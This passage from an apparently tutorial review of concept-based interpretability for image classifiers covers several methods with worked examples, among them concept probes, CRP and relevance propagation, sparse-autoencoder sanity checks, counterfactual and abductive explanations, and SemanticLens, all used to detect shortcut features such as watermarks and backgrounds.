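### Probes that learn the surroundings

In ordinary photographs, many distractors do accompany the concept, since horses tend to stand on grass and boats float on water. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far such cues can carry a probe. They used a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object, and for each object they deliberately built a misaligned vector. For "horse" the procedure was:

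1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on further pictures without horses until it has wrongly classified 50 of them as horse pictures.
3. Train a second probe that treats these 50 as its horse pictures, against the ordinary pictures without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same new pictures, half of which really do contain a horse.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy over the 148 concepts. The misaligned probes averaged 74%, although none of their training pictures contained the concept. Guessing gives 50%, so the ordinary probes gained 31 points, and cues other than the object itself were enough for 24 of them.

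The two vectors for a concept were also alike, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which tend to appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44. This comparison is weaker evidence than the accuracies, because the ordinary probe picked the pictures used to train the other probe, which makes some resemblance inevitable. Not every false positive reveals a background cue, either, since a probe may mistake a cow for a horse because of the cow's legs.

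To see which cues the probes had learned, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split each probe's output into contributions from positions in the image. At each position, they multiplied the activations by the corresponding weights, summed the products, and added an equal share of the probe's constant term. The resulting map sums exactly to the probe's output. The "car" probe often responded to wheels and the road under them. The "building" probe often responded to an upper corner of the image, possibly as a test for sky.

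They propose three measurements to use alongside ordinary accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is the accuracy after replacing the background of each test picture with a random image that lacks the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions on the map that falls inside the concept's outline.
- Augmentation robustness shows how little the concept score moves when one flips the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or changes its background. With $\Delta z$ for the resulting change in the activations and $v$ for the concept vector, it is 1 minus the average of $|v \cdot \Delta z| / \lVert \Delta z \rVert$.

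The table shows their results for vectors that use the same weights at every position in the image. "Outline" vectors come from training on outlined objects, much as in Net2Vec. Each "mixed" vector is the average of a probe's vector and an outline vector.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Pattern-based | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
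| Outline | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |
| Mixed | 84.8% | 58.6% | 0.205 |

Hard accuracy was close to chance for every method. Part of the drop may come from the pictures, since an object in front of a random scene looks odd and may confuse the network as well as the probe. But this would not explain why the outline vectors had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy, because all the methods were tested on the same pictures.

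The pattern-based vectors did worst on both new measures, as expected when the distractor is correlated with the concept. More data did not help them. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, but a probe can use it to adjust its boundary. Pattern-based vectors are therefore a good choice only when the distractors are unrelated to the concept.

I would not rely much on augmentation robustness alone. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so even a random vector would score close to 1.

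These vectors still captured something of the concept, along with its usual surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for "dog" on all 1,000 of the network's classes. For the dog breeds, moving the activations along the vector raised the class score about 70% of the time, whichever method had produced the vector. For most other classes, the figure was near 50%. But in several late layers the dog breeds did not stand out. Probes usually separate concepts best in late layers, so choosing a layer by probe accuracy can lead to a worse diagnosis.

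The example pictures are part of the problem, as Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) pointed out earlier in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They found that explanations of the same model differed greatly depending on the probe dataset (the labelled pictures that supply the concepts). They also found that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. An explanation of "bedroom" in terms of "lamp" is doubtful if lamps are harder to detect in the network's activations than bedrooms are for the network to recognise.

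Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. This may exclude small or rare shortcuts, such as the copyright tag, that someone looking for failure modes would want to find.

### One label for several things

A vector can also mislead when the network represents a concept along more than one direction. Suppose it represents nearby cars along $(1, 0)$ and distant cars along $(0, 1)$, and 90 of 100 example pictures show nearby cars. The average direction is $(0.9, 0.1)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction for nearby cars and 0.11 with the direction for distant ones. This vector is labeled "car" but barely detects distant cars, so an analysis that uses it will miss any errors the model makes on them.

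Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, compute a separate vector for each image, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), because training sets of only 50 to 100 images already average out the smaller variants of a concept. The method is close to Net2Vec, except that it learns the weights from one image at a time.

A hundred outlined cars then give a hundred vectors, whose distribution the analyst can study. Separate clusters suggest variants of the concept, and an isolated vector marks an unusual example. If the clusters of two concepts overlap, the layer may not distinguish them well. Mikriukov and colleagues found such an overlap between cars, buses and trucks in an early layer of DETR, an object detector, which a single global vector for each concept would not have shown.

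A local vector separates a car from its surroundings in one picture, so it also depends on the background. Mikriukov and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes background bias visible. It also means a cluster may consist of cars on motorways rather than distant cars, so someone still has to look at the pictures and decide which description fits.

### Does a concept prediction depend on the concept?

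In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) used measurements to examine Margeloiu's doubts about bottleneck models' concept predictions. They define a concept's local region as the smallest part of the input that is enough to determine it, such as the tail for "tail colour". A predictor respects locality if changes outside this region do not affect its output.

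Their strictest measure, locality leakage, looks for the worst possible change outside the region. Let $g(x)_j$ be the prediction for concept $j$, between 0 and 1, and let $x'$ range over all inputs that agree with $x$ inside the region. The leakage is the average over the concepts of

$$\max_{x'} \; \big| g(x')_j - g(x)_j \big| .$$

Raman and colleagues computed this on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions, where each shape was independent of the others. The models predicted every concept perfectly, yet the leakage was at least 0.4 in all of them and above 0.9 in those with seven layers.

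Leakage is a harsh test, because the search may find patterns that no camera would record. Blacking out part of the image is a milder test. For each concept, Raman and colleagues masked the concept's own region and, separately, the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how much the prediction changed.

| Images | Concept's own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
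| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the artificial shapes, the seven-layer model passes this test easily, even though its leakage is 1.0. An adversary could change its predictions from anywhere in the image, but under ordinary masking the predictions depended on the right shape. The bird model fails, since covering a bird's tail affected its predictions about the tail barely more than covering some other part did. In one example, the predicted tail colour did not change when the tail was hidden, and Raman and colleagues think the model predicts it from the head and body.

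If a dataset contains cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, so one detector can serve for both neurons. Raman and colleagues prove more generally that when concepts are correlated, a predictor for one concept can have a low error while using only the others. Such a predictor will report the usual tail colour for a bird whose tail is unusual, which is exactly when a user would want to consult it.

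Training on more combinations of concepts helped by making predictions more consistent across images that shared a concept but differed in other ways. Weight penalties and training on adversarial examples did not bring leakage much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. Two newer designs reduced leakage on the artificial shapes to between 0.6 and 0.75, but on the bird photographs their predictions barely changed wherever the mask was placed.

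### Comparing sparse autoencoders with random features

A person or a program can usually find some name for a sparse autoencoder's feature, so the test is whether trained features do better than features that should mean nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point combined about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for every input, recovered 99.9%.

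In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct well while missing rare features, which is a problem when searching for rare shortcuts.

For the activations of real language models there is no list of true features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. In one version the decoder directions never changed. Another fixed the encoder weights, which determine the inputs that activate a feature. A third let the decoder directions move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. On the usual measures these baselines came close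 to full training:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a program | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits of the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A good score isn't enough to establish that a feature is meaningful, but the results don't show that trained features are meaningless, partly because the baselines still learn a good deal. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start can reach 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 is far above chance.

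Training looks more useful when features are compared with human labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each annotated attribute, such as a spotted breast, they searched for up to three features that together are active on the images with that attribute and inactive on the rest.

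A feature may match "spotted breast" only because it responds to a species that has one. So Klotz and colleagues also had an image generator edit photographs to change a single attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and removed failed edits by hand. After this edit, features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The score adds the two effects, so if the "spotted" features switch on in a net 30% of the pairs and the "solid" features switch off in a net 20%, it is 0.5.

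Trained autoencoders clearly beat untrained ones on both tests, and the untrained ones had an editing score near zero. Three measures from earlier work did not separate the two reliably, and one gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score. Training therefore does find features that follow human concepts, at least in image models. But an entirely untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than the partly trained ones of Korznikov and colleagues, and neither study ran the editing test against those harder baselines.

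The editing test also showed a drawback of large dictionaries. As the dictionaries of TopK autoencoders trained on bird photographs grew, the features' match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but their response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some features in the larger dictionaries evidently matched an attribute without responding to edits of it.

Automatic scores for feature names do not settle whether a label is right either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., 2026), one language model guesses a feature's meaning from captions of image patches, and a language model then uses that guess to predict the feature's activations on other images. More accurate predictions earn a higher score. The paper also checks this approach in a user study. The standard interpretability measures correlated neither with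 this score nor with one another, so an autoencoder that scores best on one measure may score poorly on another.

### Checks before believing a label

Some of these tests need only access to a concept's score. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into small regions, masks different combinations of them, and records how the score changes. It then fits a simpler model that predicts the change from which regions are masked. The audit checks whether the important regions are the medically relevant ones, whether masking more of the relevant evidence changes the score more, and whether the explanation stays stable when the analysis is repeated or a date or logo is added to the image.

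On photographs of the retina, a segmentation model located its concepts better than a model that answers questions about images. The question-answering model did better when blood vessels were masked, and was more stable under some of the added marks. The simpler model explained 85% of the variation in the segmentation model's scores, but that figure is little evidence that the label is right, because a detector that responds consistently to the wrong thing is just as easy to predict.

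For the "ripples" vector, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Retrain the vector on ripple pictures from another source. If its direction or its TCAV score changes a lot, the result belongs to the pictures rather than to the network.
2. Compute the pattern-based vector as well. If the two vectors give opposite signs for "waterbird", look for a distractor before reporting either.
3. Measure accuracy on calm lakes and on rippled puddles in a street, where ripples and open water come apart.
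4. Compute a vector for each picture and see whether they form one cluster or several.
5. Mask the ripples, then mask an equally large area elsewhere. Only the first mask should lower the concept score much.
6. Edit some photographs so that the water is smooth but otherwise unchanged. The concept score should fall, and it should stay about the same if only the colour of the water changes.
7. Repeat the tests on a vector trained with shuffled labels or, for an autoencoder feature, on untrained and partly random autoencoders. If these do as well, the tests are too easy.

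Passing shows only that the vector represents ripples. Testing whether ripples cause the model's errors requires an intervention. A vector that fails may need only a new label. For example, if this one responds to calm lakes as strongly as to rough ones, "open water" is a better label, and open water is also a more likely shortcut for a bird classifier.

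## Which concepts led to one particular prediction?

Suppose a bird network labels a photograph of a sparrow over a lake "waterbird", and the vector for ripples has passed the checks above. A high TCAV score would show that ripples tend to raise the waterbird score across many photographs, but the network may have mislabelled this one because of the sparrow's posture.

To explain the prediction, an analyst can divide the waterbird score among the concepts that contributed to it. She can also change the concepts and see when the label changes. The two methods may give different results, because a concept can contribute a lot to a score that would have been high enough without it.

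### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the heatmaps in the horse case, divides the score. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Neuron $i$ sends neuron $j$ in the next layer the amount $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, its activation times the weight of the connection, and these amounts add up to $z_j$. If neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$, each neuron that feeds it receives a share in proportion to what it sent:

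$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

An example network has three neurons, A, B and C. A and B take the image as input, and C computes the waterbird score from their outputs. The image has only two regions, the bird with the value 1 and the water with the value 2.

| Neuron | Computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × bird + 0.5 × water = 3 + 1 | 4 |
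| B | 1 × bird + 2 × water = 1 + 4 | 5 |
| C | 1 × A + 1.2 × B = 4 + 6 | 10 |

The relevance of C is its score, 10. A supplied 4 of this and B supplied 6, so A's relevance is 4 and B's is 6. The bird supplied three quarters of A's input, so it gets 3 of A's 4 points and the water gets 1. The bird supplied a fifth of B's input, so it gets 1.2 of B's 6 points and the water gets 4.8. In total, the bird's relevance is 4.2 and the water's is 5.8.

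The relevances add up to 10 at every stage, a property called conservation. Conservation holds exactly here because the neurons have no constant terms. In practice some relevance is lost, partly because most versions of the rule add a small number to $z_j$ to avoid dividing by almost zero.

A heatmap of this image would show two regions of similar brightness, but not that A responds mostly to the bird and B mostly to the water.

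### Isolating one channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separate these contributions by blocking part of the backward pass. In Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the analyst chooses one or more channels in a layer (a channel is the output of one filter). The algorithm sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero and then continues as before:

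$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\; \delta_j \; R_j(x \mid \theta).$$

$\theta$ stands for the choices, including the class to explain, and $\delta_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In the example, keeping only channel B gives the bird a relevance of 1.2 and the water 4.8, while keeping only channel A gives them 3 and 1. The two maps add up to the ordinary heatmap, and each map's total is that channel's contribution to the score, which is 6 for B and 4 for A. An analyst can also add up each channel's relevance inside one part of the image to see which channels mattered there.

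For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap was brightest on the bird's head. CRP located a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel there, but the channel that contributed most to the prediction responded to dots on the body.

CRP itself does not supply the names. The usual way to interpret a channel is to collect the images that activate it most strongly. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which collects the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class. The two methods rank the images in a dataset by different sums over the channel's neurons:

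$$T_{\text{act}}(x) = \sum_i z_i(x), \qquad T_{\text{rel}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x \mid \theta).$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the channel. The analyst then looks at the top 8 or 12 images, masked except for the regions the conditional heatmap highlights.

Channels that are active on the same image can differ in their relevance to a prediction, as Achtibat and colleagues show with four channels that all respond to buttons and keys. All four were active on a photograph of a remote control. Two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and one had none. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The four channels look redundant if we consider only their activation. Because a channel's relevance depends on the class, RelMax can also give a separate set of examples for each class that uses the channel.

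Both methods, at least initially, treat each channel as one concept, although Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that concepts are generally spread over sets of filters.

### The watermark on the safe

Achtibat and colleagues tried CRP on a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The heatmap for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. For each filter in a late layer, they added up the relevance inside this band, and then they examined the filters with the highest totals.

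The images that most strongly activated these filters contained white strokes of all kinds, whereas in the images chosen by RelMax the strokes formed written characters. This suggests that the network was using text to recognise safes, much as the older PASCAL model used the copyright tag to recognise horses.

Achtibat and colleagues then tested how much the prediction depended on the filters. They set the 20 filters with the most relevance in the band to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four most likely classes. The filters contributed to the prediction but did not determine it, and the researchers conclude that the network can also recognise the safe by other features. Judging by relevance alone would have overstated the problem for this photograph. The researchers also report an example in which the prediction depended strongly on such an artefact.

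They then searched in reverse, starting from one of the filters, number 361, and using RelMax to look for other classes in which it had high relevance. Images of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, and the network was using the filter to classify them correctly. The lettering was thin and pale enough for people to overlook, but the filter's heatmap showed where it was.

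The search also turned up pumas and spiderwebs, where the filter responded to whiskers and to the web itself. These are sound uses of a detector for thin white lines. Deleting the filter could therefore make pumas harder to recognize, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the filter only for the affected classes.

The reverse search is the most useful part of the study for finding failure modes, because it led from one photograph to several classes that nobody had suspected. But it found cases where the network used a watermark to predict correctly, which doesn't establish that the network fails on mops without watermarks. The safe example shows that it may not.

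### Can people use these explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people recognise a shortcut. They fine-tuned two VGG16 networks on ImageNet, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of predictions on images with such a border and had to say whether it had influenced the prediction. The researchers recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods.

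| Explanation | Right when the border mattered | Right when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, both established ways of making heatmaps, were the best and worst of the four heatmap methods. The others were LRP itself and SHAP. CRP's advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant against all four.

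The people who saw Integrated Gradients did worst but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% in the CRP group. The CRP group rated its explanations the least clear. Asking users which explanation they prefer would therefore have been a poor way to choose a method.

Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in 27.4% of the cases where it had no influence. They also knew in advance which artefact to look for, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest studying this prior knowledge separately. An auditor who doesn't know what the shortcut is has a harder task, and the fox experiment with CRAFT shows that an explanation that helps with a simple bias may not help with harder errors.

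### Relevance for a named concept

To ask with CRP whether a surfboard contributed to a detection, an analyst would first have to find the surfboard channel, and there may not be one. Motzkus and colleagues start from a concept vector instead. Their method, global-to-local concept attribution (glCA), has four steps:

1. Compute a vector $v$ for the concept in one layer from labelled pictures.
2. Use LRP to pass relevance from the prediction back to that layer.
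3. Project the relevance $R$ onto the vector, $R_{\text{CAV}} = R \cdot v$.
4. Continue with LRP from there to the pixels.

CRP for one channel is the special case in which $v$ is 1 for that channel and 0 for all the others.

The projection does not conserve relevance. In the three-neuron network, the relevance of A and B was $(4, 6)$. Suppose the vector for ripples is the unit vector $v = (0.28, 0.96)$. Then $R \cdot v = 1.12 + 5.76 = 6.88$. The backward pass needs one number per neuron, and the usual geometric projection would give $6.88\,v = (1.93, 6.60)$. These add up to 8.53 instead of 10, and B's relevance has risen from 6 to 6.60. The result can still show where the ripples are in the image, but its total doesn't measure how much of the score is due to ripples.

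Motzkus and colleagues consider this reasonable because the projection filters out whatever is unrelated to the concept. They also use the ratio of projected to original relevance to rank images by how much the model used the concept. Ranking is a weaker use of the numbers than dividing up a score.

They tested glCA on two object detectors, SSD with a VGG backbone and Faster R-CNN with a ResNet backbone. Because a detector finds many objects in a picture, the backward pass can start from all of them, some of them, or one. One test measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside the concept's outline. For most concepts, Net2Vec vectors did best in their best layer, as expected, since they are learned from outlines. Pattern-based vectors scored much lower in most layers but beat the others on "plant".

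In another test, the researchers removed pixels in order of their relevance to the concept, and the detected object's score fell much faster than when they removed random pixels. But the pattern-based vectors did especially well here, probably because they include more of the surroundings, as Motzkus and colleagues suggest. So the test establishes that the highlighted pixels matter to the detection, but not that they show the concept.

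The vectors also represented some examples of a concept better than others. When the researchers sorted pictures by how much the detector used "wheel", pictures with similar scores tended to show wheels of similar size and orientation, in similar contexts. A low score for one picture, such as one of an office chair with small wheels, can therefore mean that the vector did not capture the concept there, even though the detector used it.

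Finally, Motzkus and colleagues looked for misleading concepts in detections of people. Their detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, many of which contain several kinds of object. They computed Net2Vec vectors for "surfboard", "stop sign" and "skis" and applied glCA to individual "person" detections. All three concepts received clearly positive relevance, although none of these objects is needed to recognise a person.

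This makes it plausible that the detector would miss a surfer without a board, or report a person where there is only a board. But the detector found the people in these examples, and the researchers do not report whether it still found them after the board or skis were removed. The watermark on the safe also had positive relevance, but it turned out not to be decisive.

### What would have corrected the error?

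Relevance explains the network's score. When the prediction is wrong, an analyst may care more about a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the network to get it right. In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) look for a small change in concepts that would correct a given mistake.

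Their method needs access to the inside of the model but not to its training data. They begin with a bank of 170 concepts, including objects, settings such as "snow", textures, and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, they train a linear classifier on 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without it. They discard the two concepts whose classifiers get less than 70% of new pictures right, leaving 168. They scale each concept's vector $\tilde c_i$ so that one unit is the largest amount of the concept in their example pictures.

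For a misclassified image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the algorithm then searches for a weight $w_i$ for each concept:

$$\min_{w}\; L\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde c_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w \rVert_2 \quad \text{with } w^{\min} \le w \le w^{\max}.$$

The function $b$ is the network up to the chosen layer, and $t$ is the rest of it. The loss $L$ is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The next term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes the algorithm toward changing few concepts. The limits keep the changes realistic. The algorithm can't add more of a concept that the classifier already finds in the picture, remove a concept that is absent, or go beyond the largest amount seen in the examples.

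As a simplified example, suppose the score of the correct class is 1.2 points too low. Removing one unit of "water" would raise it by 2 points, and adding one unit of "field" would raise it by 1.5. The smallest correction is to remove 0.6 units of water. But if the limits allow the algorithm to remove only 0.4 units, the score rises by 0.8 points, and the algorithm has to add 0.27 units of field to gain the remaining 0.4 points. The explanation would then be water −0.40, field +0.27.

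In an example from Abid and colleagues, a network labels a picture "African crocodile" with 78% probability. The weights are −0.79 for water and +0.43 for field, so the network would have been more likely to choose the correct label if the picture had shown less water and more field. The developer responds by training the network on pictures of zebras in more varied surroundings.

The algorithm balances the size of the change against the probability of the correct label, so the "smallest change" it finds depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it may stop before the label changes. If the bank contains both "water" and "sea" and their vectors are nearly parallel, a slight difference between them can decide which one appears in the explanation.

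Abid and colleagues tested the method on errors whose cause was known. They set up 20 training scenarios with five kinds of animal. In each, one animal appeared only with a particular confounder, for example dogs only in snow, so that the model would misclassify dogs without snow. They also trained control models on random samples. They report that the method identified the planted correlation from a single misclassified image. This is a stronger test than showing plausible explanations, but the method could find the confounder only if it was in the concept bank.

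The 70% accuracy requirement is also weak. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' deliberately misaligned probes averaged 74%, though on different images and a different network. A concept may therefore enter the bank with a vector that mostly represents its usual surroundings.

*Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, 2023) removes the need for example pictures. It defines each concept with text, using a model like CLIP, and maps between that model's space and the classifier's. This makes it easier to add concepts to the bank.

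### Concepts that suffice and concepts that change the label

A counterfactual gives one recipe for correcting an error, but there may be many. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, try to list them systematically. They use two definitions:

- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction. If the analyst keeps these concepts and erases any or all of the others, the label stays the same.
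- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that can change the prediction. If the analyst erases these and keeps the others, the label changes.

"Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do.

Suppose that a network outputs "waterbird" whenever it finds either ripples or both a swimming outline and blue. A photograph with all three concepts has two abductive explanations, {ripples} and {outline, blue}. Changing the label requires removing ripples and either the outline or blue, so the contrastive explanations are {ripples, outline} and {ripples, blue}. Erasing any one concept leaves the label unchanged, so an analyst who tested the concepts one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

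The study uses vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, which are too large to check every combination, since 300 concepts have $2^{300}$ subsets. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the part of the network after the chosen layer is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original label. They can then test whether a set of concepts is sufficient by erasing all the others and running that part of the network once.

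The assumption fails when a concept counts against the label. If "forest" tends to shift the model's prediction from waterbird to landbird, restoring it may change the prediction. Canizales and colleagues support the assumption with experiments, but the concepts that violate it may be particularly interesting in a search for failure modes.

The paper takes concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder and uses a linear map to relate them to the network's own activations. It compares three ways of erasing a concept, including a new one that makes the activations perpendicular to the erased concepts' vectors without changing the other concepts' scores. Keeping one concept and erasing 299 may produce activations unlike those of any real photograph, which was also a concern about CRAFT's importance scores.

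For some correctly labeled photographs of deer, the concept "forest" alone was sufficient for the prediction, and "harbour" was sufficient for some ships. Cues like these fail when the object appears somewhere else. A single image can also have many explanations. For cars that a ResNet18 network classified correctly, one combination of methods found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per photograph, so an auditor who sees only one can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

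Canizales and colleagues deal with this by counting which explanations recur across a group of images with the same outcome, such as trucks that the network mislabeled as something else. In each of the four groups they discuss in detail, five explanations were enough to cover every image with the best erasure method for that group. Explanations with one or two concepts usually covered more images than longer ones. Some recurrence is expected when each image has hundreds of explanations, but coverage dropped considerably when the researchers mixed images with different outcomes, so the explanations seem characteristic of their groups.

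Some of the frequent explanations make little sense. When CLIP classified satellite photographs, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common explanations for "annual crop". One explanation for lakes mistaken for forest combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". Canizales and colleagues had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each class, and found that many explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. They take irrelevant concepts as a sign of spurious reasoning, but for "rat" in satellite photographs, it seems more likely that the concept vector was mislabeled. They raise a similar possibility for the VGG networks, whose less plausible explanations may come from the linear map.

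The counterfactual algorithm of Abid and colleagues aims at the correct label and can add concepts as well as remove them. A contrastive explanation only requires a different label, which matters for repairing errors. Suppose the network calls a truck a car, and erasing "road" changes the prediction to boat. Then {road} is a contrastive explanation, although the prediction is still wrong.

### An error traced through the layers

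These methods describe the concepts in one layer. By the time a concept reaches a late layer, the mistake may already have happened. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, build a graph of concepts over several layers. For each class they do the following:

1. Divide the images of the class into regions with similar activations, starting at the deepest layer and splitting each region further in earlier layers.
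2. Run the regions through the network again with everything else blacked out, and sort them into clusters in each layer. Each cluster is a concept and becomes a node in the graph.
3. Connect an earlier concept to a later one. The strength of the connection is the share of the later concept's regions for which a small step along the earlier concept's vector brings the later activations closer to the centre of the later cluster.

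The last step applies TCAV with a later concept in place of the class score. A graph over four layers took about 15 minutes to compute, and one over all layers took 36 hours.

Kowal and colleagues examine a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet50 labeled "rickshaw". They built a graph for each class, divided the photograph into regions in the same way, and checked which graph contained the concept closest to each region. The wheel and the handlebars matched tricycle concepts. From the second of the four layers onwards, most regions matched rickshaw concepts, including the folding hood and the background. They also note that the photograph lacked other concepts typical of tricycles, such as children.

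The trace narrows down where the error might arise, because the hood matched a rickshaw concept almost from the start. If it had matched a tricycle concept until the last layer, one would suspect the final stage of the classifier instead. Kowal and colleagues say only that the hood and the background may cause the error. The evidence supports no stronger claim, since similarity to a rickshaw concept does not prove that the region decided the label. In a separate test on 50 classes, suppressing discovered concepts reduced accuracy faster than suppressing random directions, which is evidence that the concepts generally affect predictions. Supporting the diagnosis for this photograph would require a similar test that suppresses the hood and leaves the background alone.

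### Why one error is not a failure mode

Even if that test succeeded, it would explain only one photograph. Suppose a test set contains 200 tricycles, 40 of which have a hood. In one scenario, the network mislabels 20 of the 40 hooded tricycles and 8 of the 160 others. The error rates are 50% and 5%, so hooded tricycles are a failure mode. In a second scenario, it mislabels 2 of the 40 and 8 of the 160, so both error rates are 5%. Hooded tricycles are then not a failure mode, even though the hood might have caused both of those 2 errors. The misclassified photograph and its explanation could be identical in the two scenarios.

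Collecting more errors doesn't show whether a concept caused them. If every mislabeled tricycle had a hood, the hood would look like the cause, but the correctly labeled tricycles might all have hoods too. An explanation that covers a group of mislabeled trucks has the same weakness until someone checks how often it also applies to trucks that the network labels correctly.

For the tricycle, the comparison also has to separate the effect of the hood from that of the background, since both matched rickshaw concepts. That would require images of tricycles with hoods in playgrounds and tricycles without hoods on the kind of street where rickshaws usually appear.

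## How can a whole model be searched for concepts it should not use?

The tricycle analysis began with a mistake that someone had noticed, but a network may also depend on folding hoods, watermarks or palm trees without having made a visible mistake yet. To find such cues, an auditor can start with the network, work out what each neuron responds to, and pick out the neurons that affect a class but respond to something other than that class. The last layer before the output of a ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons, too many to examine by hand for every class.

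### Placing every neuron in CLIP's space

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, leave most of that work to CLIP. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the institute where most of them work, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in August 2025. The figures given here come from the preprint. An audit with their tool, SemanticLens, has six steps:

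1. For each neuron, collect the images in a dataset that activate it most, usually 30.
2. Crop each image to the part the neuron responded to, which CRP locates.
3. Feed the crops to CLIP, which turns each into a list of numbers called an embedding, and average the embeddings.
4. For the class under audit, write one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and have CLIP turn these phrases into embeddings too.
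5. Measure how close each neuron's average is to the phrases on each list.
6. Weight each neuron by its relevance to the class.

Let $E_k$ be the set of crops for neuron $k$ and $F(x)$ the CLIP embedding of crop $x$. The neuron's position in CLIP's space is

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} F(x).$$

Its two alignment scores are

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{valid}}} \big[ s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \big], \qquad a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{v \in V_{\text{spur}}} \big[ s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k) \big].$$

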